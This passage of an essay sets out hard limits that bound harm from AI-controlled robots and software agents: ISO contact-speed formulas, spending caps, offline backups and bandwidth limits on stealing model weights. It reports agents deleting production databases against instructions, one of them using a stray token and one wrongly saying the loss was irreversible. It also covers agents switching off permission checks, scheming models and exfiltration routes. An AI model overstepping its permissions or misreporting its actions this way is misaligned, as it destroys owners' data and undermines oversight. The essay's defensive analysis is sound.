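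ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025 (IBF Solutions, *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*). The contact limits moved unchanged into an annex of the standard's second part (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). The new edition also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including whether the arm is holding something dangerous such as a knife.

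ISO's limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study that tested 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which slow, sustained contact began to hurt. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO doubles the force limit for most of the body, but not for the head and face.

Setting a robot's limits at the onset of pain is cautious because pain normally begins before injury. Researchers can also measure pain in volunteers, whereas injury data come mostly from corpses, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents. But results from healthy adults are a poor guide to what a toddler or a frail patient can tolerate, and ISO acknowledges that the data are limited.

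### From a force to a speed

ISO's calculation treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. A robot of mass *m*ᵣ moving at speed *v* hits a stationary body part of mass *m*ₕ. The spring represents the flesh, and its stiffness *k* is the force needed per unit of compression.

On contact, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both are moving at the same speed, which conservation of momentum gives as:

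*u* = *m*ᵣ*v* / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

The spring has then absorbed the difference between the kinetic energy before the collision and the kinetic energy at that moment:

½*m*ᵣ*v*² − ½(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)*u*² = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

Engineers call *μ* the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under a force *F* holds energy *F*²/2*k*, so if *F* is the most force the body part may experience:

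*F*²/2*k* = ½*μv*², and the top speed is *v* = *F* / √(*kμ*)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists ISO's values for the hand and the chest. Both have a force limit (*F*) of 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg. The hand has a stiffness (*k*) of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The chest is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, and has an effective mass of 40 kg. The contact energy, *F*²/2*k*, is therefore 0.13 joules for the hand and 0.39 joules for the chest.

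ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. An arm with 8 kg of moving parts that carries 1 kg counts as 5 kg. Against a chest, the reduced mass is 5 × 40 / 45 = 4.44 kg, and the top speed is 140 / √(25,000 × 4.44) = 0.42 metres per second, about a third of walking pace. The same formula gives these limits for heavier arms:

| What the arm hits | 5 kg arm | 20 kg arm | 80 kg arm |
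|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.70 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.66 m/s |
| Hand, pinned against a table | 0.23 m/s | 0.11 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Chest | 0.42 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Face | 0.16 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

These speeds use the limits for sustained contact. For a brief impact, the speeds for a free hand and for the chest double.

A heavier arm has to move more slowly, but how much more slowly depends on whether the hand it hits can move. A free hand is so light that any of these arms knocks it aside. A pinned hand can't move away, so *m*ₕ is effectively infinite and the flesh absorbs all of the arm's energy. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO's formula does not explicitly cover this case. If an engineer ran a 20 kg arm at the free-hand speed of 0.67 metres per second and it pinned a worker's hand against a table, the force would be about 820 newtons, nearly six times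 the limit.

A single speed limit is cruder but easier to enforce. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of part 2 of the ISO standard's new edition treated any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. But by ISO's model, a 20 kg arm moving at that speed would hit a face with 130 newtons, twice the limit of 65.

The speed *v* is also measured relative to the person. If someone walks into a stationary robot at 1.6 metres per second, *v* is higher than every speed in the table, so the bound covers only the robot's contribution to *v*.

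A robot that can't tell which part of the body it might hit has to keep to the speed limit for the face. For a common research arm, Zanella and colleagues put this limit at 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the arm could pin someone. At the lower speed, reaching across a one-metre bench takes ten seconds. Owners therefore have good reason to add cameras and let the robot speed up when nobody is near, but the bound on harm then depends on the software that interprets the images.

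### Motors, gears and speed monitors

The most direct hard limit is a small motor. Power is force multiplied by speed, so a motor that delivers 20 watts at the end of the arm can push with 80 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. Gears that halve the speed double the force to 160 newtons, so gearing alone can't make a robot both slow and weak, but a smaller motor can. The arm also has to be light, because even a weak motor can gradually accelerate a heavy arm to a dangerous speed.

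The 2025 edition puts such machines in Class I. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), a Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second. A steady push of 50 newtons is below ISO's limit for every part of the body. The standard allows these robots to have less reliable safety functions, SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. This makes sense if the motor can't push harder than 50 newtons, but much less sense if only a setting stops it.

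Stronger robots usually depend on safety-rated speed monitoring, which is software in a dedicated part of the controller that measures the robot's speed and stops it if it moves too fast. The 2025 edition covers speed monitoring in detail, along with software limits on where the arm may go, and Hartmann and colleagues see a possible shift from physical stops to monitored limits. The makers of the Therac-25 also replaced physical safeguards with software, but under far weaker rules. The 2025 edition calls for checks, such as checksums, on the safety settings, and for user authentication where a threat assessment shows it is needed.

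A separate speed monitor is a hard limit only if the agent can't edit the safety settings. Some of these settings look harmless, such as the weight of the load. But if the monitor calculates its speed limit from that weight, an agent that enters too low a number will cause it to allow too high a speed.

Software can also make a robot appear safer than its hardware. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm yield on contact as if it were lighter, and in simulations this let the arm work faster within ISO's limits. But if the controller fails during a collision, the person feels the arm's true mass. A designer who doesn't trust the controller should calculate with the true mass, in the arm position where it is greatest. ISO's rule of taking half the moving mass usually gives a cautious estimate, but Zanella and colleagues note that the estimate can be too low in some positions.

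### Harms at any speed

A robot run by a general-purpose model may pick up almost anything, but ISO's contact limits are based on a fairly blunt surface. Zanella and colleagues show that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, and that the tabulated forces are based on an area of about one square centimetre. If the 5 kg arm holds a tool with a tip of one square millimetre, its speed limit against a chest falls from 0.42 metres per second to about 4 millimetres per second. Factories would not run a robot that slowly, so they would have to sheathe the blade or keep it out of the robot's reach.

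The formula applies less well to heat and chemicals. The severity of a burn depends on temperature and contact time, so a slow robot holding a hot pan may do more harm than a fast one. Pouring acid gently does not make it less corrosive. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, give the examples of a robot handing a knife to a toddler and an automated laboratory releasing toxic compounds.

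They overstate the case when they argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. ISO 10218 also requires a general risk assessment, and its new edition covers hazards such as heat. However, an assessor needs to know what the robot will handle, which is realistic for a factory cell with six tools but not for a robot that might open any cupboard in a house. The first part of the standard doesn't apply to household products or to service robots in public places anyway, according to its scope in ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

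*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that puts a can on a table in a kindergarten. If the can is too near the edge, a child who bumps the table may knock the can off. After falling 60 centimetres, it is moving at 3.4 metres per second, however slowly the robot put it down. The paper proposes training the robot to keep objects at least 10 centimetres from the edge. A raised rim on the table would be a hard limit, and it would also work when a teacher put the can down.

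The model's own judgement is a poor substitute for such measures. Odinokov and Yavorskiy summarise a Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in which models had to respect a robot's physical limits while interpreting what they saw. Every model broke the constraints at least 30% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a lower error rate would still not bound the worst-case harm. Text filters don't solve the problem either. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action, and they call for hardware safeguards as well as safer software.

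For harms of this kind, engineers can often limit the surroundings more easily than the robot. A laboratory can give its robot 50-millilitre bottles and lock up the larger ones. A care home can set its water heater so that no tap runs hot enough to scald. These measures work only for hazards that somebody has thought of, and there are far fewer to think of when a robot does one job in one room.

Capable hands also make a hard limit more difficult to define. Alt and colleagues warn that a robot with access to its own hardware might remove its guards. It could unscrew a mechanical stop without any reprogramming. A small motor is more secure because the robot would have to find and install a larger motor, not just remove a part.

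### When cutting the power is dangerous

An emergency stop on a factory arm cuts the power, and brakes hold the arm still, but a two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut. If the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of gravity drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, 300 times the chest's energy limit in ISO's model, even for a brief impact. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but limiting the robot's walking speed would hardly reduce it.

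*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety study at Siemens of a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. The researchers surrounded its workspace with standard safety equipment, including a light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses a line of beams. In an ordinary installation, the last step in the safety chain is a pair of switches that cut the power. Siemens's reference design gives these switches a dangerous failure rate of about one in 79,000 years of operation. The G1, however, has to stay powered and keep its balance, which depends on the manufacturer's software, and nobody has established a rate for how often that fails.

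The robot also can't stop instantly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step, and stopping too hard may make it fall. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace.

They cut off communications in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. The twelve successes are encouraging, but if the trials were independent, a robot that failed 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all twelve.

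A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the problem, and many factories have the flat floors it needs. Where legs are necessary, owners can keep people far enough away that the robot cannot fall on them, or support it from an overhead rail. Either measure removes some of the flexibility that owners presumably wanted when they bought a humanoid.

ISO has no finished standard for industrial robots that must balance. According to the proposal for one, ISO's existing standards leave out the risks of these robots. ISO lists the resulting document, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, as a committee draft. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that ISO had published none of five planned texts on humanoid and legged robots, although the European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20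 January 2027. According to the German standards body DIN, the draft excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, so even the finished standard may not cover a humanoid that carries them.

China has proposed at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), but it wants the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, before the full set of standards is due.

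### A coding agent at a robot maker

An AI agent that writes a robot's software can endanger people near the robot, even if the agent never controls it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through such a case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. Its chief executive wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. The safety team must consider both honest mistakes and scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The company requires a very low risk of physical harm to its own and its customers' employees, and less than $10 million in damage from failures in the agent's code.

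Four people worked on the case for twelve weeks. They started with a published argument from Google DeepMind that the model was not capable of scheming, but found objections they could not resolve. They then limited the agent to product development and widened the analysis to include the company's code testing and the environment its robots work in. This let them add controls, but they had little evidence that the controls were adequate. The proposal to deploy the agent became a decision to invest in further controls and evidence.

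This is a sensible outcome, and physical limits would help a company stay within the $10 million threshold. Suppose a faulty release reaches every robot at once, and each robot's hardware caps the damage it can do at $25,000. The threshold then allows a fleet of up to 400 robots. If the cap instead depends on a speed monitor whose code the agent can edit, the same release could remove the cap, and the company could not justify the $25,000 figure. The agent should therefore have no access to the safety controller's code or settings. Injuries need a separate limit, since a fleet could do less than $10 million in damage and still kill someone.

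### One software update away

RAND, an American policy research institute, applies similar reasoning to whole countries. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of an adversary equipped with AI. Their worst scenarios assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about when it might arrive. But the danger from a shared update doesn't depend on such advanced AI, because an ordinary intruder who controlled a manufacturer's update server could also reach every robot that accepts its updates.

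Vermeer and colleagues recommend limiting robots' speed, torque and range of motion for some uses, and giving each robot only the hardware its task requires. They observe that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Limits built into the hardware protect better against hacking, because a malicious update can erase a torque limit stored in software but can't enlarge a motor. Manufacturers can also leave out the computing power needed to run a large AI model, which an update can't add, although a robot with a network connection could still be controlled by a model running elsewhere.

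They also suggest that robots accept updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. This would stop someone from reprogramming a robot over the air while it works. It wouldn't stop a malicious update sent through the official channel, and a fleet that charges every night could receive it within a day. Manufacturers could release updates gradually. If 1% of robots received a new version each day and the company noticed the problem after three days, 97% of the fleet would still have the old software.

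The RAND proposals also include a secure wireless channel so that authorised people can take control of a malfunctioning robot. They could use it to steer a runaway vehicle away from a crowd, but an intruder who broke into the channel would have the same control. A channel limited to one command, to move to a safe place and shut down, would give an intruder much less control.

Vermeer and colleagues concede that few restrictions on robots' capabilities come without an economic cost, and some useful jobs require strength. A robot that lifts a 70 kg patient has to exert about 690 newtons, nearly five times ISO's limit for force on the chest. Padding can spread that force safely during a lift, but the same motors could crush someone. A hospital could use weak robots to deliver meals and linen, and have nurses lift patients with a hand-operated hoist.

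## Limits on money, data and bandwidth for agents that touch no machinery

A weak motor can keep a hospital robot from crushing anyone, but an agent that works only through computers has no motor to limit. It can pay a bill, delete a file or copy a document in seconds. Bounding the harm requires something outside the agent's reach to limit the total it can spend, destroy or send out. In 2012, ordinary software at an American stockbroker quickly ran up losses when nothing enforced such a limit.

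### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in an order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to stock exchanges. It once used a function called Power Peg for this, which counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

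In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting, called a flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted what it had traded.

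In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own and would have to buy back.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started Power Peg as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

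### A limit with nothing behind it

The unwanted trades collected in an internal account that had a $2 million limit. If the position grew at a steady rate to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, it passed $2 million in less than a second. Passing the limit did not stop the trading, because Knight had never connected the limit to the router.

Instead, Knight relied on people watching a program called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades were made. PMON raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Senior staff noticed a large position building when the market opened, but the account mixed trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

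Checking the size of each order would not have helped much, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The damage came from many trades added together, as it came from MCAS's repeated commands on the 737 MAX.

Federal rules already required a limit on the total. The SEC had adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and all of it was in force by the end of November 2011. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers to have controls designed to prevent the entry of orders above "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds". Preventing entry means checking an order before it reaches the market, whereas PMON could only report what had already happened.

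Let *P* be the size of the current position, *O* the value of orders that the broker has sent but that have not yet traded, *x* the value of a new order and *L* the threshold. The router should send the new order only if:

*P* + *O* + *x* ≤ *L*

The SEC found that Knight's position limits left out *O*. If *L* were $2 million and a fast router sent $5 million of orders before the first trade was reported back, *P* would still be zero, and a check on *P* alone would let all of the orders through.

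Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. In that review, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself failed. In October 2011 the company lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data to generate live quotes, and it fixed only that problem. Yet Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had certain strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

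Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss, to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The risk of such a loss should have been a much stronger incentive than the risk of a fine, but apparently nobody at Knight had worked out how large the loss could be.

Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its positions. At that rate, a $2 million limit that actually blocked orders would have kept the loss near $140,000. This is an estimate rather than a worst-case bound, because a stock that Knight had sold without owning could rise indefinitely before Knight bought it back. A strict bound would require either a ban on such sales, which would limit the loss to what Knight had paid for its stocks, or an option that caps the price of buying the stock back.

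Knight's losses also don't include the effect on other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

A cap on trading may leave a firm stuck with a losing position. Engineers can reduce this risk by letting through orders that shrink the position and blocking only those that enlarge it. But the router then needs an accurate, current record of the position, which PMON did not provide on a busy day.

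### Spending caps held by a bank

Rule 15c3-5, as published on GovInfo, also requires the limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive" control, so a customer whose trading program goes wrong can't raise the limit on its own account. Knight lacked this separation on 1 August because the faulty router and the limit that should have stopped it belonged to the same company.

A bank can enforce a similar limit on an AI agent. Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a payment card with a limit of $500 a month. When the agent tries to pay, the shop asks the bank that issued the card to approve the amount, and the bank refuses if too little of the $500 is left. The check is software, but it runs on the bank's computers, so it is a hard limit as long as the agent can't log in to the company's bank account and raise it. An instruction to the agent to spend no more than $500 is far weaker.

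Visa and Mastercard both announced payment services for AI agents in April 2025. Each replaces the card number with a digital token for the agent to use, and Visa's service lets the cardholder set spending limits and conditions. The cardholder chooses these limits, whereas rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have limits.

The worst case can be several times the number printed on the limit. If the agent can use *n* cards, each with a monthly limit *L*, and spends in *m* calendar months before anyone notices, the most it can spend is:

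*n* × *L* × *m*

An agent with three cards, each limited to $500 a month, can spend $6,000 if nobody checks for three months, because that period can span four calendar months. Some shops can also charge slightly more than the bank approved, such as when a restaurant adds a tip. A prepaid card without automatic refills gives a simpler bound, because the agent can spend roughly no more than the card's balance.

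None of this covers money the company comes to owe in other ways. An agent might order goods on account or start cloud computers that the provider bills for at the end of the month. Budget alerts for cloud services often work like PMON, sending a message when spending passes a threshold but letting it continue. An agent that sets prices can lose money without making a payment, for example by selling a $40,000 car for $1. A company would need a separate limit for each of these, such as a prepaid cloud account and a minimum price in a sales system that the agent can't edit.

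A spending cap mainly protects the owner of the money. Five hundred dollars is a small loss for most companies, but it may be enough to rent computers for an attack on someone else.

### Two databases

Agents can destroy data without spending anything. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code. The agent then deleted a live database, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025). *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (The Register, 2025) reports that Lemkin had also told it not to change any code without permission.

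The agent's output stated that the deletion could not be undone, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. But the news site The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to the article *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Anyone in Lemkin's position would benefit from checking the recovery options with somebody other than the agent.

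The best-documented similar case of 2026 happened on 24 April to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and the company's hosting provider, Railway, also published an account. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

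Crane says the agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless someone requested them. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too, and PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

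Railway eventually recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups. These backups had existed all along, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

### Instructions, permissions and copies

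PocketOS had several safeguards, and the most important difference between them was what the agent had to do to get past each one.

| Safeguard | Example | What it takes to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rules against destructive commands | The agent ignores or misreads the rule |
| Permission | A token that can change only web addresses | The agent finds a broader token |
| Delay | Railway holds deleted data for 48 hours | Nobody notices in time, or the agent destroys the data another way |
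| Copy in the same place | Backups on the deleted volume | The command that deletes the original |
| Copy under separate control | Railway's offsite backups | Access to a second system |

Instructing an agent not to delete data makes a deletion less likely but does not reduce the worst-case harm. Crane likewise wrote that system prompts, an agent's standing instructions, are "advisory, not enforcing".

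Restricting an agent's permissions does lower the bound if it puts the dangerous command out of the agent's reach, but it is hard to know what the agent can reach. PocketOS had created its token to manage web addresses and did not realise that the token could also delete volumes. Crane says all such tokens had full powers. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower ones, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both have a stake in the answer, but on either account the agent had more authority than its owner thought. The company therefore has to search the agent's surroundings for stray passwords as well as read its list of permissions.

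Even a leading AI developer can lose track of its agents' permissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's disclosures, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Staff discovered what had happened because of the deletions.

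Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has applied its 48-hour delay to every deletion made through its API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that API deletions had previously bypassed the delay. The change takes little effort and would have spared Crane a difficult weekend. But the delay will have expired if an agent deletes something on a Friday evening and nobody tries to open it until Monday.

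The delay also applies only when a volume is deleted. An agent with the database password can empty the database and leave the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had accidentally erased data this way asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply called the two "very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguards were for infrastructure-level deletions.

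A copy protects against both kinds of deletion if the agent can't reach it. The most secure copy is on an unplugged disk, since no command can erase a disk with no connection. The disk has to be plugged in to receive new data, though, so a careful company alternates between two disks and never connects both at once. This routine is a procedural limit, and it can fail because people forget to follow it.

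An unalterable copy avoids the trips to the cupboard. The storage company accepts new data but refuses to change or delete it before a set date, even if the account's owner asks. Like the bank's spending cap, this is a hard limit for an agent that has only the customer's passwords. It can conflict with a customer's legal duty to erase someone's personal data. An agent could also fill the storage with junk that the customer must pay to keep for years, so the spending cap and the copy have to be designed together.

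For backups, separate control matters more than the number of copies. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that the deletion also removed the fund's duplicates in another region. A backup with a different company saved its data. The same article notes that in May 2026 Google Cloud took Railway offline by blocking its account, less than a month after Railway had rescued PocketOS. A customer whose only backup is with its hosting provider also depends on that provider's suppliers.

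### How much data an agent can destroy

With a copy out of the agent's reach, the greatest loss depends on how old the copy is. Suppose a company starts a copy every *I* hours, each copy takes *c* hours to finish, and customers create *r* new records an hour. The worst moment for a deletion is just before a copy finishes, because the company then has to go back to the one before. The most it can lose is:

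*r* × (*I* + *c*)

A rental business that takes ten bookings an hour, an invented figure, would lose the following:

| Newest usable copy | Bookings lost |
|---|---|
| Three months old, as PocketOS first feared | About 21,600 |
| Daily copies that take an hour | Up to 250 |
| Hourly copies that take five minutes | Up to 11 |

Moving from a three-month-old copy to daily ones removes almost 99% of the loss. Hourly copies would save 240 more bookings, but the company has to decide whether that is worth the extra storage. Keeping a second database continuously in step with the first protects against a broken disk, but not against an agent deleting data, because the second database will repeat the deletion.

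The formula assumes that somebody notices at once. An agent that quietly enters wrong prices may do so for days, and every copy made in that time will contain the errors. If the fault goes unnoticed for *D* hours, the company has to return to a copy from before it began, and the loss can reach:

*r* × (*I* + *c* + *D*)

If the company makes daily copies and a fault lasts ten days, it will lose or have to check by hand 10 × (24 + 1 + 240) = 2,650 bookings. If it keeps each copy for only a week, it will have no clean copy, so it should keep some copies for much longer than it expects a fault to go unnoticed.

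Companies often discover weaknesses in their backups only when they need them. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data. In another case that year, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, destroying months of work (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). A company can test its backups by restoring one onto a spare computer every few months and timing how long it takes.

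### Slowing the theft of a model

Backups don't prevent harm that comes from someone else obtaining the data, but a slow connection can help if the files are very large. The best-known use of this limit is to protect model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the weights are hard to move unnoticed because they are so large, and that security systems can block unusually heavy outbound traffic. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had taken over much of its network would have great difficulty copying out a model before being detected.

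If the weights have size *S* and the connection carries at most *r* a day, copying them out takes:

*t* = *S* / *r*

The announcement gives no rates, so suppose the model is 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the limit is 5 gigabytes a day. Copying the model would take 200 days. The limit helps only if somebody notices and stops the copying within that time, but defenders could make many more mistakes and still stop it than if copying took an afternoon.

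A thief can shorten the time by compressing the weights, which means storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality. Cutting the size to a quarter reduces 200 days to 50. If the data centre has ten exits, each with its own 5-gigabyte limit, the thief can use them all and finish the compressed copy in five days. As with an agent's payment cards, the limit has to apply to the total across all exits.

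The developer also has to let the model's answers out. A service that sends 100 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each (again invented figures) sends 200 gigabytes a day, 40 times the limit. The developer therefore needs a separate route for answers, and has to check that nobody is hiding pieces of the weights in them. Someone who could disguise stolen data as 1% of that traffic would get 2 gigabytes a day and need 500 days to take the full terabyte.

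Anyone with a router's password can change a rate limit set in its software, and an agent that maintains the network might have that password. A line that physically cannot carry more than about 0.46 megabits a second (5 gigabytes a day) has no such setting, but it would be too slow for much legitimate work, which may be why Anthropic described its approach as gradual. Neither kind of limit prevents someone from carrying data out on a disk.

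### The state of the limits in 2026

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 still lists bandwidth limits among ten security controls for its model weights, along with others such as requiring two people to approve access. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps, let alone work out *t*.

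The protections are also meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack techniques from their scope, and says that no leading AI developer can currently withstand them. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this inadequate for models as capable as Anthropic's latest. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights are at most as secure as the companies that provide the computers they run on. Each additional data centre needs its own limit on outgoing bandwidth, and the weakest limit determines how fast the weights can be copied out.

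An agent inside the developer's network poses a similar problem to a thief, since it may already have access to the weights. A low enough transfer rate would slow it down whatever its intentions. Such an agent is more like the insiders Anthropic leaves out of its published scope than a criminal breaking in from outside, so that scope is less reassuring than it first appears.

### Small files get through

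A bandwidth limit is almost useless for anything small. At 5 gigabytes a day, these would take:

| What leaves | Assumed size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 200 days |
| 10,000 transcripts of a model's work | 500 megabytes | 2.4 hours |
| A small firm's customer database | 100 megabytes | 29 minutes |
| A password or access key | 100 bytes | About 2 milliseconds |

The transcripts matter because a competitor can train its own model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack if they measurably improve the other model. A competitor can collect them as a customer, without breaking in. Anthropic shortens and paraphrases the model's reasoning before sending it out, which makes the transcripts less useful for training, but the company admits that this defence is not yet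 very robust.

An access key is smaller still. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not obtain any weights, but they had little need for them because the key let them use the models.

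Harmful actions also need very little bandwidth. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a test 122 times on several models, with their usual safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. In ten runs, the models took action against real targets. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project inside a genuine bug fix, which would normally be a few kilobytes of text. Blocking internet access removes this risk only if agents cannot get around the block. Software isolation failed the same month, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

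Limiting the value of a small secret is more practical than limiting how fast it can leak. A company can give its agent a key that expires after an hour, works only from the company's network and has a $50 spending cap enforced by the provider. The agent could still leak the key in two milliseconds, but whoever received it would have little to gain. A customer's medical history stays sensitive for decades and can't be limited this way, so the company would have to keep it where the agent can't read it.

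## What changes when the agent is general-purpose

A spending cap, an offline copy and a small motor each limit one kind of harm. An assistant built on a general-purpose model can cause several kinds in one afternoon, because email and code can be used for almost anything. Suppose a water utility with 20,000 customers gives its office such an assistant. It can read and send email from a utility account, write code (including programs for the plant's PLCs) and read the plant's measurements, but it has no permission to operate equipment. The review below applies the four phases of CCE to this invented example.

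### An office assistant at a water utility

In Phase 1, the managers decide what they can't tolerate: unsafe water reaching a customer, more than eight hours without supply, a loss above $200,000, and the disclosure of customers' records. CCE normally assumes that an adversary is already inside the network. Here the team assumes that the agent will use every tool it has in the most harmful way, whether through a mistake, an intruder's instructions or a goal of its own. The team skips the weighted scoring because the managers have already judged every event on the list intolerable.

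Phase 2 reveals several places where the utility relies on the agent without an independent check. The engineer who loads the agent's PLC programs runs tests that the agent also wrote. The laboratory emails its results to an inbox that the agent sorts. Outside services send password-reset links to the same inbox, so the agent could get into accounts that aren't on its list of permissions. The plant's measurements are safer because they reach the office over a one-way link that can't carry commands back to the plant.

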